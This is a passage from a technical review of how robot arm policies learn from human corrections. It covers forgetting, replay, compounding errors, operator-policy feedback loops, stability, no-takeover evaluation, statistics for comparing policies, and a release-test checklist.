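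The third ingredient was a large pretrained model. Hu and colleagues measured how much the gradients of a new task overlap with the weights that matter for pretraining tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.02 for the VLA and 0.16 for a network with 12 million weights, which suggests that a large network can learn new tasks with less disruption to existing skills. But size alone does not prevent forgetting, since the same VLA forgot almost everything under supervised training.

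### A residual policy over a frozen base

A residual policy avoids the problem at its source by leaving the old weights alone. Liu, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-ResRL*, apply this to a policy trained from demonstrations. The robot executes

action = base policy's action + λ × correction,

where the correction comes from the operator when she intervenes and from a small residual network otherwise. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, limits how far the correction can move the robot. If a correction can be at most 10 mm per step and λ = 0.2, the arm stays within 2 mm of the base policy's action at each step.

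The residual network is trained with reinforcement learning, and a person judges whether each run succeeded. As in HIL-SERL, each training batch mixes human corrections with other experience. Liu, Mai and colleagues tested this on a real arm that picked up an electrical plug, stood it upright, or inserted it into a socket. The base policies, a diffusion policy and π0.5, succeeded 50% to 80% of the time. With the residual, success rose above 90% after 40 to 90 minutes of training.

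In an hour of training on the socket task, the arm made 15 emergency stops without human help and 2 with it. Force readings raised the success rate from 50% to 93%, because the gripper hid the socket from the cameras.

Since the base policy's weights never change, switching the residual off restores the old behaviour exactly, which replay and EWC do not guarantee. This guarantee holds only while the residual is off. If it stays on while the robot sorts cables, it adds corrections it learned from plugs. It can also disturb the easy parts of the task it was trained for. A robot with several tasks therefore needs a reliable way to select the right residual, or none. Liu, Mai and colleagues did not test whether the robot could still perform other tasks.

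### Updating an assistant after every use

Forgetting is a particular risk when updates are frequent and each contains very little data. ILSA, a shared-control system for assistive robot arms, updates its policy after each use with a fine-tuning procedure designed to learn from the few new examples while preserving prior knowledge. In a study with 20 participants, people completed tasks faster with ILSA than with assistance that did not keep learning.

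That result supports updating the assistance, but faster completion does not show that the system kept every earlier skill. A user who has spent a week teaching an arm to reach around a new obstacle still needs it to open the fridge as it did before. To check this, the team would have to repeat the old tasks without the obstacle after the updates.

### Retraining or replaying

Retraining from a fixed starting point treats old and new tasks alike, but it takes longer with every task the robot learns. Fine-tuning is faster, but RoboCopilot's results came from retraining and TIDE did not test long-term retention, so neither shows how well a policy keeps its skills through a long series of small updates.

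Zhu and colleagues found that retraining isn't necessarily better than replay, even when there is enough compute to do it. They trained one policy on all five tasks together for 24,000 steps, the same total as a policy that learned the tasks in sequence with replay. Training together gave average scores of 82.6 on the one-armed tasks and 83.2 on the two-armed ones, while replay gave 97.2 on both. They attribute the difference to conflicts between tasks that the policy learns at the same time.

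For the one-armed tasks, though, most of the gap comes from pressing a button, where the jointly trained policy scored 33.3 and the other policy scored 100. On the other four tasks, the jointly trained policy averaged 94.9 and the other averaged 96.5. Hu and colleagues found the opposite in simulation, where joint training was ahead by 1 to 5 points. Retraining is therefore a sound choice for a small set of tasks, but other methods can match or beat it.

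Retraining also cannot protect skills that the team has no recordings of. In Hu and colleagues' experiment with supervised training, success on tasks outside the training set fell from 51.5% to 1.1%. A team that relies on what a VLA learned in pretraining should test those skills too, and record demonstrations of the ones the team needs.

Replay is the best starting point for most teams that learn from corrections. The replay store should hold demonstrations of every other task the robot still has to do and ordinary successful runs of the corrected task. Zhu and colleagues' 20% is a reasonable first share for the other tasks, with the rest split between corrections and ordinary runs. None of these studies tested that mixture on corrections, so the team has to measure performance on the old tasks and the easy cases after each update. A drop may be temporary, but if it persists over several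 updates, the affected task needs a larger share of the replay.

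## Why a corrected robot can behave erratically

A policy can keep all its old skills and still behave erratically. The arm may drift off its path, waver between two ways around an obstacle, or start performing badly after an update. These faults need different remedies and are easiest to tell apart by when they appear.

Engineers can start by running one saved version of the policy several times without intervening. If the arm drifts or wavers, the cause lies within the run. If the arm is steady on its own but the operator's corrections grow from session to session, the operator and the policy may be reacting to each other. If each version is steady but success rises and falls from one version to the next, the updates are the cause. A jolt that occurs only at a takeover is a handover fault. A policy trained by reinforcement learning may also behave erratically because its critic is faulty.

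Four causes can make a single run erratic:

| Cause | What the logs show | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing errors | The distance from the demonstrated path grows by a similar factor at each step | Start the arm slightly off the path and see whether the gap closes | Record recoveries from small deviations; execute longer action chunks if the arm is stable by itself |
| Mixed strategies | Sideways commands change direction, or the arm heads between two sensible paths | Generate 50 predictions from one image and look for two groups | Agree on one strategy, or commit to a chosen one for longer |
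| Copying the last action | The arm carries on after the situation has changed | Give the policy a false previous action and see whether its output follows | Add or upweight recordings of moments when the right action changes |
| Needless recovery | The arm backs off although the force readings show no jam | Count recoveries in runs without a fault | Correct earlier, and train on more ordinary runs |

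### Errors that grow during a run

Suppose the policy's command is off by 0.1 mm at every step, and each step also multiplies the existing deviation by a fixed factor. The factor depends on the physical task and on how the policy reacts to being off course.

| Factor per step | Deviation after 10 steps | After 25 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.65 mm | 0.93 mm | 0.99 mm |
| 1.0 | 1.0 mm | 2.5 mm | 5.0 mm |
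| 1.1 | 1.6 mm | 9.8 mm | 116 mm |

If a robot arm starts 1 mm off course and its error grows by a factor of 1.1 at each step, then at ten steps a second it will be almost 12 cm off course after five seconds. A policy with half the initial error would reach the same deviation only about seven steps later.

The bounds for behaviour cloning and DAgger don't cover this problem, because they depend on how often the policy's action differs from the expert's. In continuous motion, a command of 4.99 mm instead of 5 mm counts as a complete disagreement. The error rate ε is therefore close to 1, which makes the bounds useless.

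Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that errors can grow exponentially even in an apparently harmless system, where disturbances die out both when nobody acts and when the expert is in control. For some such systems, the extra cost of running the learned policy is at least of the order of

1.05^H × ε,

up to a ceiling. Here H is the number of steps and ε is now the average size of the policy's error on the expert's recordings. For 100 steps, the factor is about 130. The result applies to every method that learns only from expert recordings and produces a smooth policy without memory, even if the policy adds random noise of a fixed kind. If the system is unstable when nobody acts, the factor can be 2^H for any policy at all.

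An expert who never strays leaves no record of how the system responds to deviations. In a simplified version of the paper's example, a deviation x becomes either 1.1x + u or −1.1x + u after the action u, and the recordings fit both possibilities. The action u = −1.1x removes the deviation in the first case but multiplies it by −2.2 in the second. Doing nothing makes the deviation grow by a factor of 1.1 in either case, and no other fixed multiple of x stops it from growing in both. The 1.05^H result does not apply to a policy with memory, because such a policy could try an action, see what happened and adjust.

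Simchowitz and colleagues also trained policies on a simulated system taken from their proof. As training went on, the error on held-out recordings fell while the deviation in actual runs rose. Random commands did better than every learned policy because the system damped them on its own. The test shows that a low imitation error is no evidence of steady behaviour, though not how common the problem is, since they designed the system to be difficult.

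Action chunks helped in the same test. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, explain why. While a chunk runs, the policy cannot react wrongly to a deviation, and a stable system shrinks it. Suppose each step reduces the deviation to 90%, but the policy's reaction at the start of each chunk triples it. Over a chunk of ℓ actions, the deviation changes by a factor of

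3 × 0.9^ℓ.

This value is 2.7 for single actions, 1.05 for ten and 0.94 for eleven, so deviations shrink here once chunks reach eleven actions. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a stable system, chunks of moderate length keep the total deviation within a constant multiple of the error on the recordings, however long the task is. The guarantee doesn't apply if the robot predicts eleven actions but replans after one, so it has to execute the whole chunk. The drawback is that, at ten actions a second, the robot acts for about a second without using new images.

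If the system is unstable by itself, action chunks are not enough, and the demonstrations must be recorded differently. Zhang and colleagues add small random disturbances to the expert's actions during some demonstrations and record the action the expert intended. The data then show how to recover from small deviations. Some demonstrations must be left undisturbed, because the noise shifts the path, and a policy trained only on shifted paths can keep an error that more data won't remove. In a simulated running task, this simple method matched more elaborate iterative ones. In a simulated humanoid task, DAgger could do worse, partly because its poor early policies led the robot into situations that were not useful to learn from.

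Zhang and colleagues conclude that, in theory, repeated interaction with the expert is unnecessary. This is a serious objection to teaching by takeovers, but their proof assumes a deterministic expert who recovers reliably from disturbances. It also concerns situations close to the expert's path, and a wedged connector is far from that path. A human operator may also react to the noise she feels in the controls, which would change the demonstration.

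The result suggests taking over early. If the operator waits until the arm is 2 cm off course, the recording shows how to return from 2 cm but not from 2 mm. An error that grows by a factor of 1.1 per step goes from 2 mm to 2 cm in only about 24 steps.

### Two strategies in one policy

A robot arm can often pass a clamp on either side, but a policy that averages recordings of both routes heads straight for the clamp. Corrections can introduce conflicting routes even when the demonstrations were consistent, because the operator may correct the arm using a route the policy never takes. Teegavarapu and colleagues found signs of such differences between participants and the policies those participants supervised.

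Diffusion policies can represent both routes. Simchowitz and colleagues note that this is the usual reason for choosing them, although in their tests these policies also helped when the expert had only one strategy. But a diffusion policy may also switch routes partway through a run. If it predicts four chunks before reaching the clamp and picks a side at random each time, it stays on one side in only one run in eight. With two longer chunks, it does so in half the runs. Real policies should switch less often than this, and mostly near the fork, because once the arm has moved left, its observations favour continuing left.

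The simplest remedy is for all operators to guide the arm past the same side of the clamp. If both routes are necessary, the policy can take the chosen route as an input that stays fixed until the arm has passed the clamp.

### Copying the last action

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a car that learns to stop at a yellow light. A driver who is braking now was almost always braking a moment ago, so the previous action predicts the next one very well. If the policy receives its own previous action as an input and brakes once by mistake, that input makes it more likely to keep braking.

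Suppose a driver makes ten decisions a second and changes pedals six times a minute. A policy that always repeats the previous action is wrong on only 6 of the 600 decisions recorded each minute, a 1% error, but it never changes pedals when it drives on its own.

Other researchers had called this *causal confusion*, meaning that the policy treats something that merely accompanies the driver's decision as its cause. Spencer and colleagues argue that it is covariate shift. In the experiments they examined, the data contained every relevant variable, so a large and varied enough dataset would teach the right behaviour. If they are right, the most useful recordings are of moments when the action has to change, including when a person takes over from a stuck robot. Hiding the previous action from the policy is less attractive, because this input often helps keep the motion smooth, and the policy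 may be able to infer the action from the car's speed anyway.

#### Three regimes of covariate shift

How much damage covariate shift does depends on what the policy can represent and where the expert has been. Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes:

- *Easy:* the policy can represent the expert's behaviour exactly. With enough demonstrations, the error goes to zero and behaviour cloning is sufficient.
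- *Goldilocks:* the policy cannot copy the expert exactly, but the expert has visited every situation the policy will reach, at least occasionally.
- *Hard:* the policy cannot copy the expert exactly, and it reaches situations the expert never visited. In the worst case, the extra cost grows with T² unless the expert gives more help.

In the Goldilocks regime, let C be the largest ratio between how often the policy and the expert are in the same situation. The extra cost of behaviour cloning is then at most the smaller of

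TCuε and T²ε,

where u is again the cost of recovering from one error and ε the share of wrong actions on the recordings. With T = 100, ε = 0.01, u = 1 and C = 5, the limit is 5 instead of 100.

Spencer and colleagues propose a family of methods called ALICE to remove the factor C. One version runs the policy in a simulator to see which situations it reaches, then reweights the existing recordings to match. A situation that makes up 1% of the recordings but 5% of the policy's own runs counts five times as much. This version requires a good simulator but no new demonstrations.

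They could not show much practical benefit because behaviour cloning already did well on the standard benchmarks. On a simulated walker, for example, it scored 5,349 against the expert's 5,496. They conclude that these benchmarks belong to the easy regime and that the field needs harder ones.

An arm that jams connectors in ways nobody demonstrated is in the hard regime. Takeovers can move it closer to the Goldilocks regime by adding the missing situations to the data. But all these bounds are based on the number of disagreements, so even a policy in the easy regime can drift if the motion magnifies small errors.

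### Recovering when nothing is wrong

Giving corrections extra weight can make the arm recover too often. Suppose a jammed connector and a properly seated one look the same to the camera, and one in ten such views in the recordings shows a jam. Using the weights from the earlier Sirius example, 5 for interventions and 0.46 for autonomous execution, backing off makes up

5 / (5 + 9 × 0.46) = 55%

of the training weight for that view. The policy may then back off more than half the time, although only 10% of the connectors are jammed. A force reading that separates the two cases would solve the problem without changing the weights. Late corrections add to it, as Jiang and colleagues found when they counted needless recoveries.

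### When the operator and the policy adapt to each other

Celemin and colleagues point out that teachers have to adapt to a learner whose behaviour keeps changing. An operator who has spent an hour pulling the arm to the left may keep doing so after an update has made it unnecessary. The next policy learns from these pulls, drifts left, and needs a stronger correction to the right.

A small model shows when this settles down. Let p be the policy's sideways error in millimetres and h the operator's correction. After each update,

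new p = p + kh,

new h = −gp.

The *learning gain* k is the share of the correction that the policy absorbs, and g is the strength of the operator's response. The new correction depends on the old p because the operator is still responding to the version of the policy she is used to. The table starts with an error of 10 mm and an operator who overcorrects by 20%, so g = 1.2.

| Updates | Error with k = 0.2 | Correction with k = 0.2 | Error with k = 1 | Correction with k = 1 |
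|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | −12.0 | 10.0 | −12.0 |
| 1 | 7.6 | −12.0 | −2.0 | −12.0 |
| 2 | 5.2 | −9.1 | −14.0 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 3.4 | −6.2 | −11.6 | 16.8 |
| 4 | 2.1 | −4.1 | 5.2 | 13.9 |
| 5 | 1.3 | −2.6 | 19.1 | −6.2 |

The operator follows the same rule in both cases, but the error dies out with k = 0.2 and swings more and more widely with k = 1. The product kg determines how the error behaves. Below 0.25 the error shrinks without swinging, between 0.25 and 1 it swings but dies out, and above 1 the swings grow.

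Weighting the latest corrections heavily raises k. Training on all the data collected so far lowers it, because each new batch becomes a smaller share of the training data. In HiL-ResRL, Liu and colleagues limit the learned correction with a scale factor λ, which also restricts how far such swings can go.

Experimental evidence for the loop is indirect because it doesn't separate the person's adaptation from the robot's. In Xu and colleagues' small-batch training, the operator's corrections grew, which fits the model with a high gain, but small batches can also produce a poor policy without any change in the operator. In Abi Farraj and colleagues' shared-control test, the force mostly fell, which fits a low gain.

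A team can test whether policy updates are feeding a cycle of growing corrections by keeping the policy fixed for a session. If the corrections stop growing, the updates were probably the cause. Another sign is that the corrections change direction after each new version. The team can then update less often, tell the operator when the version changes, and let her practise with the new version for a few runs before recording.

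### Success that rises and falls across updates

Ai and colleagues' strawberry policy, trained with Sirius's weights, was much worse after the third round of corrections and recovered after the fourth. Losing old skills can cause such a drop, but so can two other common problems, both of which can affect a policy with only one task.

#### Each update changes the data

A new policy leads the robot into new situations, which produce new corrections and another policy. The theory behind DAgger allows for this with a *no-regret* guarantee. Let ℓ_i(π) be the error of policy π in the situations that policy i brings about. Over N rounds,

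average of ℓ_i(π_i) − lowest possible average of ℓ_i(π) for one fixed π

has an upper limit that goes to zero as N grows. In other words, the policies in the sequence do about as well, on average, as the best single policy chosen afterwards.

At least one version of the policy must do as well as the average, but it may not be the latest. If nine versions each make errors in 3% of situations and the tenth in 23%, the average is still 5%. Ross and colleagues therefore have DAgger return the version that does best in validation. They note that picking a version at random for each run has the same guarantee, but always using the latest does not.

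The later versions can even get steadily worse. Cheng and Boots (2018), in *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning*, prove this with a task of two moves, in which a very simple policy must use the same number x for both. The first move takes the robot to position θx, and the second should match that position, so the cost is (θx − x)². The expert's label for the second move is θx. Training on all the labels so far gives

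next x = θ × average of all earlier x.

The number θ measures how strongly a change in the policy changes the situations it meets. With θ = 10 and a start at x = 1, the sequence is 1, 10, 55, 220. Each update moves further from the perfect answer, x = 0, even though it was available throughout. With θ = 0.5, the sequence is 1, 0.5, 0.375, 0.31, and slowly approaches zero. The divergence at θ = 10 doesn't contradict the no-regret guarantee, because no single x fits all the labels collected in that case well.

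Cheng and Boots prove that the last policy converges when θ is below 1. For harder problems, they propose regularisation, which adds a penalty in training. In this example, adding λx² to the average loss divides each new x by 1 + λ, so the sequence shrinks for any λ above 9. The penalty works well here because it pulls x towards zero, which is the right answer. On a real task, too strong a penalty would keep the policy from fully learning the corrections it needs.

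#### Training noise

Success can also vary between versions trained on identical data. Each training step uses a random batch of examples, which makes each change to the weights slightly random. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) cloned an expert controller for a simulated two-legged walker, using 1,000 runs of 1,000 steps. The imitation error fell smoothly during training, but the reward when the policy ran rose and fell sharply, even between consecutive training steps. When they changed the weights of a good policy very slightly, its reward varied widely even though its imitation error barely changed.

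They tried 278 changes to the training procedure. Larger networks and standard regularisation did not cure the jumps, and neither did an unlimited supply of fresh expert data. Larger batches and a rapidly falling learning rate helped, but they made training much slower. The best remedy was to keep a running average of the weights:

new average = γ × old average + (1 − γ) × current weights.

Averaging the weights with γ = 0.99 reduces purely independent noise to about 7% of its original size. The real reduction is smaller because successive weights are correlated. These tests used recordings from simulated experts, but averaging requires little more than storing a second copy of the network, so it is worth trying on a real arm too.

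To find out why a robot's behavior fluctuates between releases, engineers can train the policy twice on the same data with different random seeds. If the two versions differ as much as successive releases do, training noise is enough to explain the fluctuation. If they behave alike but differ from the previous release, the new data are the more likely cause.

#### Choosing a checkpoint

A team should keep every released checkpoint with a record of its training data, and compare each new version with the best earlier one from the same starting positions. If the new version is worse, the robot can go back to the earlier one while the team looks for the reason.

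Picking the best of many checkpoints introduces its own error. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 80% and the team tests each one 20 times. The best score will average about 93%, purely by luck. The chosen checkpoint therefore needs a fresh set of tests. Cheng and Boots want the last policy to be reliable partly to avoid this extra testing.

### Motion that is stable by construction

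Instead of testing for stability after each update, engineers can restrict the policy so that every version is stable. Simchowitz and colleagues show what this would achieve. If the policy and the robot together form a stable system, the extra cost is at most

C(2 + L) / (1 − ρ) × the error on the recordings,

however long the task. Here ρ is the factor by which deviations shrink at each step, C allows for some growth before they shrink, and L measures how sharply the policy's action changes with the situation. With C = 1, L = 1 and ρ = 0.9, the multiplier is 30. Training on recordings alone does not ensure this stability, because the learner doesn't know exactly how the robot and the objects respond.

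Engineers can represent a robot's motion as a *dynamical system*, a rule that assigns a velocity f(x) to every position x. To prove that the motion ends at the target, they use a *Lyapunov function* V(x), which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and always decreasing along the robot's path. V is like height in a bowl, where a ball that always rolls downhill ends up at the bottom.

Put the target at zero and let V = ½‖x‖², half the squared distance. V falls at a sufficient rate if

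x · f(x) ≤ −c‖x‖²,

where c is a positive constant. Suppose the gripper is at (3, 4) cm, 5 cm from the socket, and the learned velocity is (1, −0.5) cm/s. Then x · f = 3 − 2 = 1, so the gripper is moving away. With c = 0.2 per second, the product must be −5 or lower. The smallest change that achieves this gives a velocity of (0.28, −1.46) cm/s, which brings the gripper closer at 1 cm/s. After ten seconds under this rule, it is at most 0.7 cm from the socket. The calculation resembles the one in a safety filter, but it makes the robot approach a target instead of keeping it away from a person.

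An operator can correct such a system while it runs. If she pushes the arm sideways around a clamp, training adds her velocity to f near where she pushed, and the addition fades with distance. The system then applies the same condition to the sum, so the arm takes a different path but still reaches the target. For example, at (3, 4), an added sideways velocity of (1.6, −1.2) passes unchanged because it moves the gripper neither closer to the target nor further away.

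But if she backs the arm directly away from the socket to free a jammed connector, the condition cancels the correction, so with this V the robot can never learn to retreat, even briefly. A more flexible V can allow detours, and a separate system for each stage of the task can allow backing off, but switching between systems needs its own proof. Standard forms of this approach also need numerical positions for the arm and the target, which a policy working from camera images doesn't directly provide. The proof covers only free motion, so it doesn't guarantee that the arm gets past an obstacle or that a connector goes in.

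Many learned policies already have a more modest form of built-in stability, because the policy outputs gripper positions and a fast conventional controller drives the arm to them. Zhang and colleagues note that this controller makes the system beneath the policy stable, as their result on action chunks requires. They tested this on a difficult simulated task of hanging up a tool, with 100 demonstrations and exact measurements of the scene. Executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, while the number of actions the policy predicted had little effect. The controller keeps the arm close to the commanded positions even when those positions are wrong. If the policy places the socket 5 mm too far to the left, the arm moves there steadily and misses.

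## Judging whether the robot is ready

A robot's success rate under supervision overstates what it can do alone, because the operator rescues runs that would have failed. *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured success with and without an operator's help on real tasks such as putting a pen in a holder and threading a nut onto a peg. With an operator ready to take over, the human and robot together completed 98% of 1,009 runs, and at least 90% in every round. On the pen and nut tasks, policies from the first two rounds of correction succeeded alone in only 14% to 54% of tests.

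Stored data can be even more misleading. Gu and colleagues store only TIDE's successful runs, so 100% of the stored runs are successes no matter how bad the policy is.

### What a falling intervention ratio can mean

Suppose an arm makes 100 runs of 30 seconds each and jams ten connectors, and the operator spends six seconds correcting each jam. The intervention ratio is 60 / 3,000 = 2%. The next day it is 1%. The ratio alone doesn't show whether the policy improved and jammed only five connectors, the connectors came from a better batch, or the arm jammed ten again and a tired operator corrected only five.

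The intervention ratio also depends on who is supervising. Ai and colleagues had three operators each correct a robot that was learning to hang up a mug. Over three rounds, their cumulative intervention ratios fell from 16.1% to 11.8%, from 34.6% to 19.9%, and from 16.4% to 14.7%. In the first round, one operator was in control about twice as much as the others.

The amount of human control also depends on where runs start. Ankile and colleagues begin many correction runs where the previous version of the policy failed, which gives the operator more to correct. Their operators were in control for about as much of the time as in ordinary collection, although the resulting policies performed better without help. With several robots, more human control can be a good sign. When Yu and colleagues ran three robots at once, they treated a longer total intervention time as evidence that the system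 was collecting useful data faster.

The ratio is therefore useful for planning an operator's day, but it doesn't measure how well the robot works alone. If the ratio falls, the team can watch some recordings without takeovers to see whether the operator missed anything.

### Testing without takeovers

In a *no-takeover evaluation*, the robot runs without human intervention from starting states that the team chose beforehand. The previous version of the policy should run from the same states in the same session. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) describes a good way to do this. The operator sets up one starting state, runs all the policies from it in random order without knowing which is which, and then sets up the next state. Changes in lighting, wear and the operator's attention then affect all the policies about equally.

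Setting up the same scene twice is hard. *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026) restored each layout from a photograph, but still dropped 5 of 33 groups of tests before scoring because it could not reproduce their layouts reliably.

The test's starting states must cover the whole range the robot will meet. One policy in the study by Ankile and colleagues succeeded 86% of the time, but 95% of its failures came from a quarter of the starting states. It therefore failed in about 53% of runs from that quarter and about 1% of the others. A test that left out the difficult quarter would have shown about 99% success.

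Teams differ on whether to reuse starting states when testing each new version of a policy. *CLIFT* (2026), which describes repeated updates to a humanoid's policy, uses identical layouts for every version, with 100 runs per task. Ankile and colleagues draw 50 new states each round because they later train on the test recordings, so their scores are comparable only within a round. A team can avoid this problem by reserving one set of states for testing and never training on it. It should still rerun the previous version each time, since the room and the robot may have changed.

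Even when a test doesn't allow takeovers, someone must be able to stop the robot at any moment, and a stopped run counts as unsuccessful. In TIDE's tests, a run that ends in a safety stop gets credit only for the milestones it has already completed. The team should write down beforehand when to stop a run. Otherwise, a nervous operator who stops runs too early will make the policy look worse than it is.

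The fixed safety layer stays on during the tests, and nobody stands within the robot's reach. The first runs can use low speed and soft parts. The team can use a dummy to test how the robot reacts to a person. *AutoEval* (2025) reduces the human work with a learned classifier that scores each run, a second policy that resets the scene, and programmed safety checks that call a person when something goes wrong. Any mistakes by the classifier affect the score.

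### How many runs are enough

If a robot succeeds in k of n runs, its observed success rate is p = k/n. A common 95% confidence interval for the true rate is the *Wilson interval*,

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

If one policy succeeds in 16 of 20 runs and another in 13 of 20, the results do not show that the first is better. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 58% to 92% for the first policy and 43% to 82% for the second. Two policies that both succeed 72.5% of the time would differ by three or more successes in over a third of such pairs of 20-run tests.

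*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) recommends about 100 runs to report a single success rate, which gives a margin of error of at most about ten percentage points either way. Comparing similar policies takes more runs. According to Gao and colleagues, an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 60% and 70% requires about 356 independent runs per policy.

Running both policies from the same starting states reduces this number, because only the states where one succeeds and the other fails help tell them apart. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* says that detecting a difference of 20 points requires 57 matched pairs. By the standard formula, this figure assumes that the policies disagree on about 30% of the states. If they disagree on half, the team needs 96 pairs.

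Scoring partial progress also helps. The same work cites a difference that took 80 runs to establish when each run was scored as a success or failure, but only 18 with a continuous score. The team should also report full successes, because a policy that always gets most of the way but never finishes can still score well on progress.

If the team checks the results five times during the evaluation, using an ordinary test at the 5% level, and stops as soon as the new policy is clearly ahead, the chance of a false finding rises to about 14%. *Sequential tests* correct for the repeated checks and let the team stop early. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) offers one for checking whether a new policy beats a baseline. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the idea to progress scores and reports up to 70% fewer runs than fixed-size tests.

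### Harm that has not happened yet

Suppose a robot completes 300 independent runs without a harmful event. If each run has probability r of a harmful event, the chance of this result is (1 − r)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when r is about 1%, so the result is still compatible with one harmful event in 100 runs. At that rate, a robot making 1,000 runs a day would average ten harmful events a day.

If n runs pass without an event, the upper limit on the event rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 such runs, or 500 hours at one minute each. The runs also have to resemble real use. Three hundred runs in an empty room provide almost no evidence about what happens when someone reaches across the bench.

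Testing alone therefore cannot establish that a robot is safe around people, but it can reveal warning signs that are more common than injuries, such as high contact forces and near misses. Success rates often don't reflect these. In one block-stacking test in *RoboEval* (2025), two policies had similar success rates, 4% and 6%, but one made the robot hit its own arms far more often.

### A release test

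A team can test each update in the following order, with the limits written down before anyone sees the results.

1. *New task.* Run the corrected task without takeovers, and score easy and difficult cases separately.

2. *Old tasks.* Test every other task the robot still has to do, and set the largest acceptable drop for each. An average such as backward transfer can hide a large loss on one task. Small tests can hide it too. A fall from 18 to 14 successes in 20 runs is a drop of 20 points, but a gap this large between two equally good policies would not be unusual.

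3. *Disturbed conditions.* Change the lighting, use an unfamiliar part, or move an object during the run. The rule for success must cover the disturbance. In *DexSkin* (2025), for example, a robot had to turn a pen to within 30° of upright, then do it again after a person had knocked it back.

4. *Behaviour at handover.* Take over and hand back at planned moments, including while the robot is touching something. Measure any jump in position or force, and how long the robot takes to follow the operator. Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, timed how long it took for the robot's motion to come within 20% of the operator's command. The median was 0.15 seconds with full takeovers, 0.20 with a blend that adapts to the operator, and 1.15 with a fixed half-and-half blend.

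5. *Safety-filter activations.* Count how often the filter changes a command, and by how much. A rise means that the new policy relies on the filter more, even if nothing dangerous happens. A sudden fall to zero may mean that a sensor has failed, which a test with a dummy can reveal.

6. *Comparison with the previous checkpoint.* Compare the two versions on all the measures above.

7. *Rollback.* Reinstall the previous checkpoint with its own action scaling and controller settings, and confirm with a few known starting states that it works as before. The team should do this before release, while the robot is standing still, so that it doesn't have to find out during an emergency whether rollback works.

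A team that tests many tasks will get some false alarms. If the robot's performance on ten tasks hasn't changed, and each task has a 5% chance of appearing worse, at least one will appear worse about 40% of the time. The team can check for a false alarm by testing that task again from new starting states.

#### An update that improves the average

In this invented example, engineers retrained a robot arm on corrections for jammed connectors. They ran each version 50 times per task from the same starting states. They allowed a drop of at most five points on any old task and a contact force of at most 60 newtons.

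| Measure | Previous version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting connectors | 35 of 50 (70%) | 46 of 50 (92%) |
| Sorting cables | 47 of 50 (94%) | 38 of 50 (76%) |
| Closing a cover | 42 of 50 (84%) | 43 of 50 (86%) |
| Average success | 82.7% | 84.7% |
| Highest contact force during insertion | 41 newtons | 74 newtons |
| Insertions above 60 newtons | 0 of 50 | 6 of 50 |
| Runs in which the safety filter acted | 3 of 150 | 11 of 150 |

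The arm's average success has risen by two points. It has become much better at inserting connectors but worse at sorting cables. There were 11 starting states from which only the previous version succeeded at sorting, and 2 from which only the new one did. If the versions were equally good at sorting, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

The engineers do not need such a calculation for the contact force, because the new version exceeded the limit. It may be succeeding more often partly because it pushes harder. Using the new version only for connectors would not solve the problem, because the excessive force occurs there.

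The engineers reject the update and keep the previous version in service. They can then add more recordings of cable sorting to the training data and check whether the operator's corrections involved hard pushing. The next version has to pass the whole test.

### What the teaching costs

A simple measure of human cost is

minutes of operator time / percentage points of success gained.

The operator's time should include watching, resetting the scene and judging the runs, as well as steering. In TIDE's session with the screwdriver bit, the takeovers lasted 48 seconds and the successful runs lasted 21.6 minutes, so counting only the takeovers would understate the operator's time by a factor of at least 27.

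The results of Ai and colleagues allow a rough comparison of corrections and extra demonstrations. A run of their peg-insertion task takes about 24 seconds, so 100 runs take 40 minutes. With 100 correction runs, success rose from 28% to 92%, which took about 0.6 minutes per percentage point gained. With 100 extra demonstrations, it rose to 48%, which took 2 minutes per point. On their four household tasks, corrections took about 1.7 minutes per point and demonstrations about 2.7. These estimates leave out resets and testing, and Ai and colleagues say they have not yet measured total operator time. Each further point will also take longer as failures become rarer, because the operator has to watch more successful runs to see each failure.

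Time doesn't show how tiring the work is, so researchers also use questionnaires. The most common is the NASA Task Load Index, in which people rate six aspects of a task, including mental demand, effort and frustration. In the weighted version, they also compare the aspects in pairs to show which mattered most.

Smith and colleagues used it with 14 novices who corrected a real arm using ordinary takeovers and blended control. Blending made them faster and let them intervene in fewer steps, but the workload result was inconclusive. Changes of control were measured as 57% smoother with blending, yet the participants' ratings of smoothness gave evidence against any difference. Questionnaires can therefore miss differences that instruments detect. They also can't show whether an operator was paying attention, since someone who has stopped watching may honestly report a low workload.

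### Non-experts as teachers

Most published corrections come from people who know the robot well, often the researchers themselves. *InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026) tested teaching by laypeople. Its 34 participants, 29 of whom had little or no experience of developing AI, taught a program to drive in a simulated racing game. They could test the policy whenever they liked and give new demonstrations from any point on the track, but the study involved no takeovers and no physical robot.

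Seventeen participants gave only demonstrations, which were used to train an ordinary neural network. The other 17 used InterPReT and could also type instructions such as "Stay within the grey track". A language model turned the instructions into a small program that determined which features of the scene the policy used and how they were connected. The demonstrations were used to set the program's numerical weights.

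| Measure (average) | Demonstrations only | InterPReT |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on the training track | 49.6 | 51.5 |
| Amount of demonstration data | 9,699 | 5,455 |
| Teaching time | 28.5 minutes | 35.9 minutes |
| Usability rating | 27.8 | 27.8 |

Both groups stopped teaching when their policies drove about equally well on the training track, but the InterPReT group needed 44% less data. The difference in teaching time could be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out that writing instructions takes longer.

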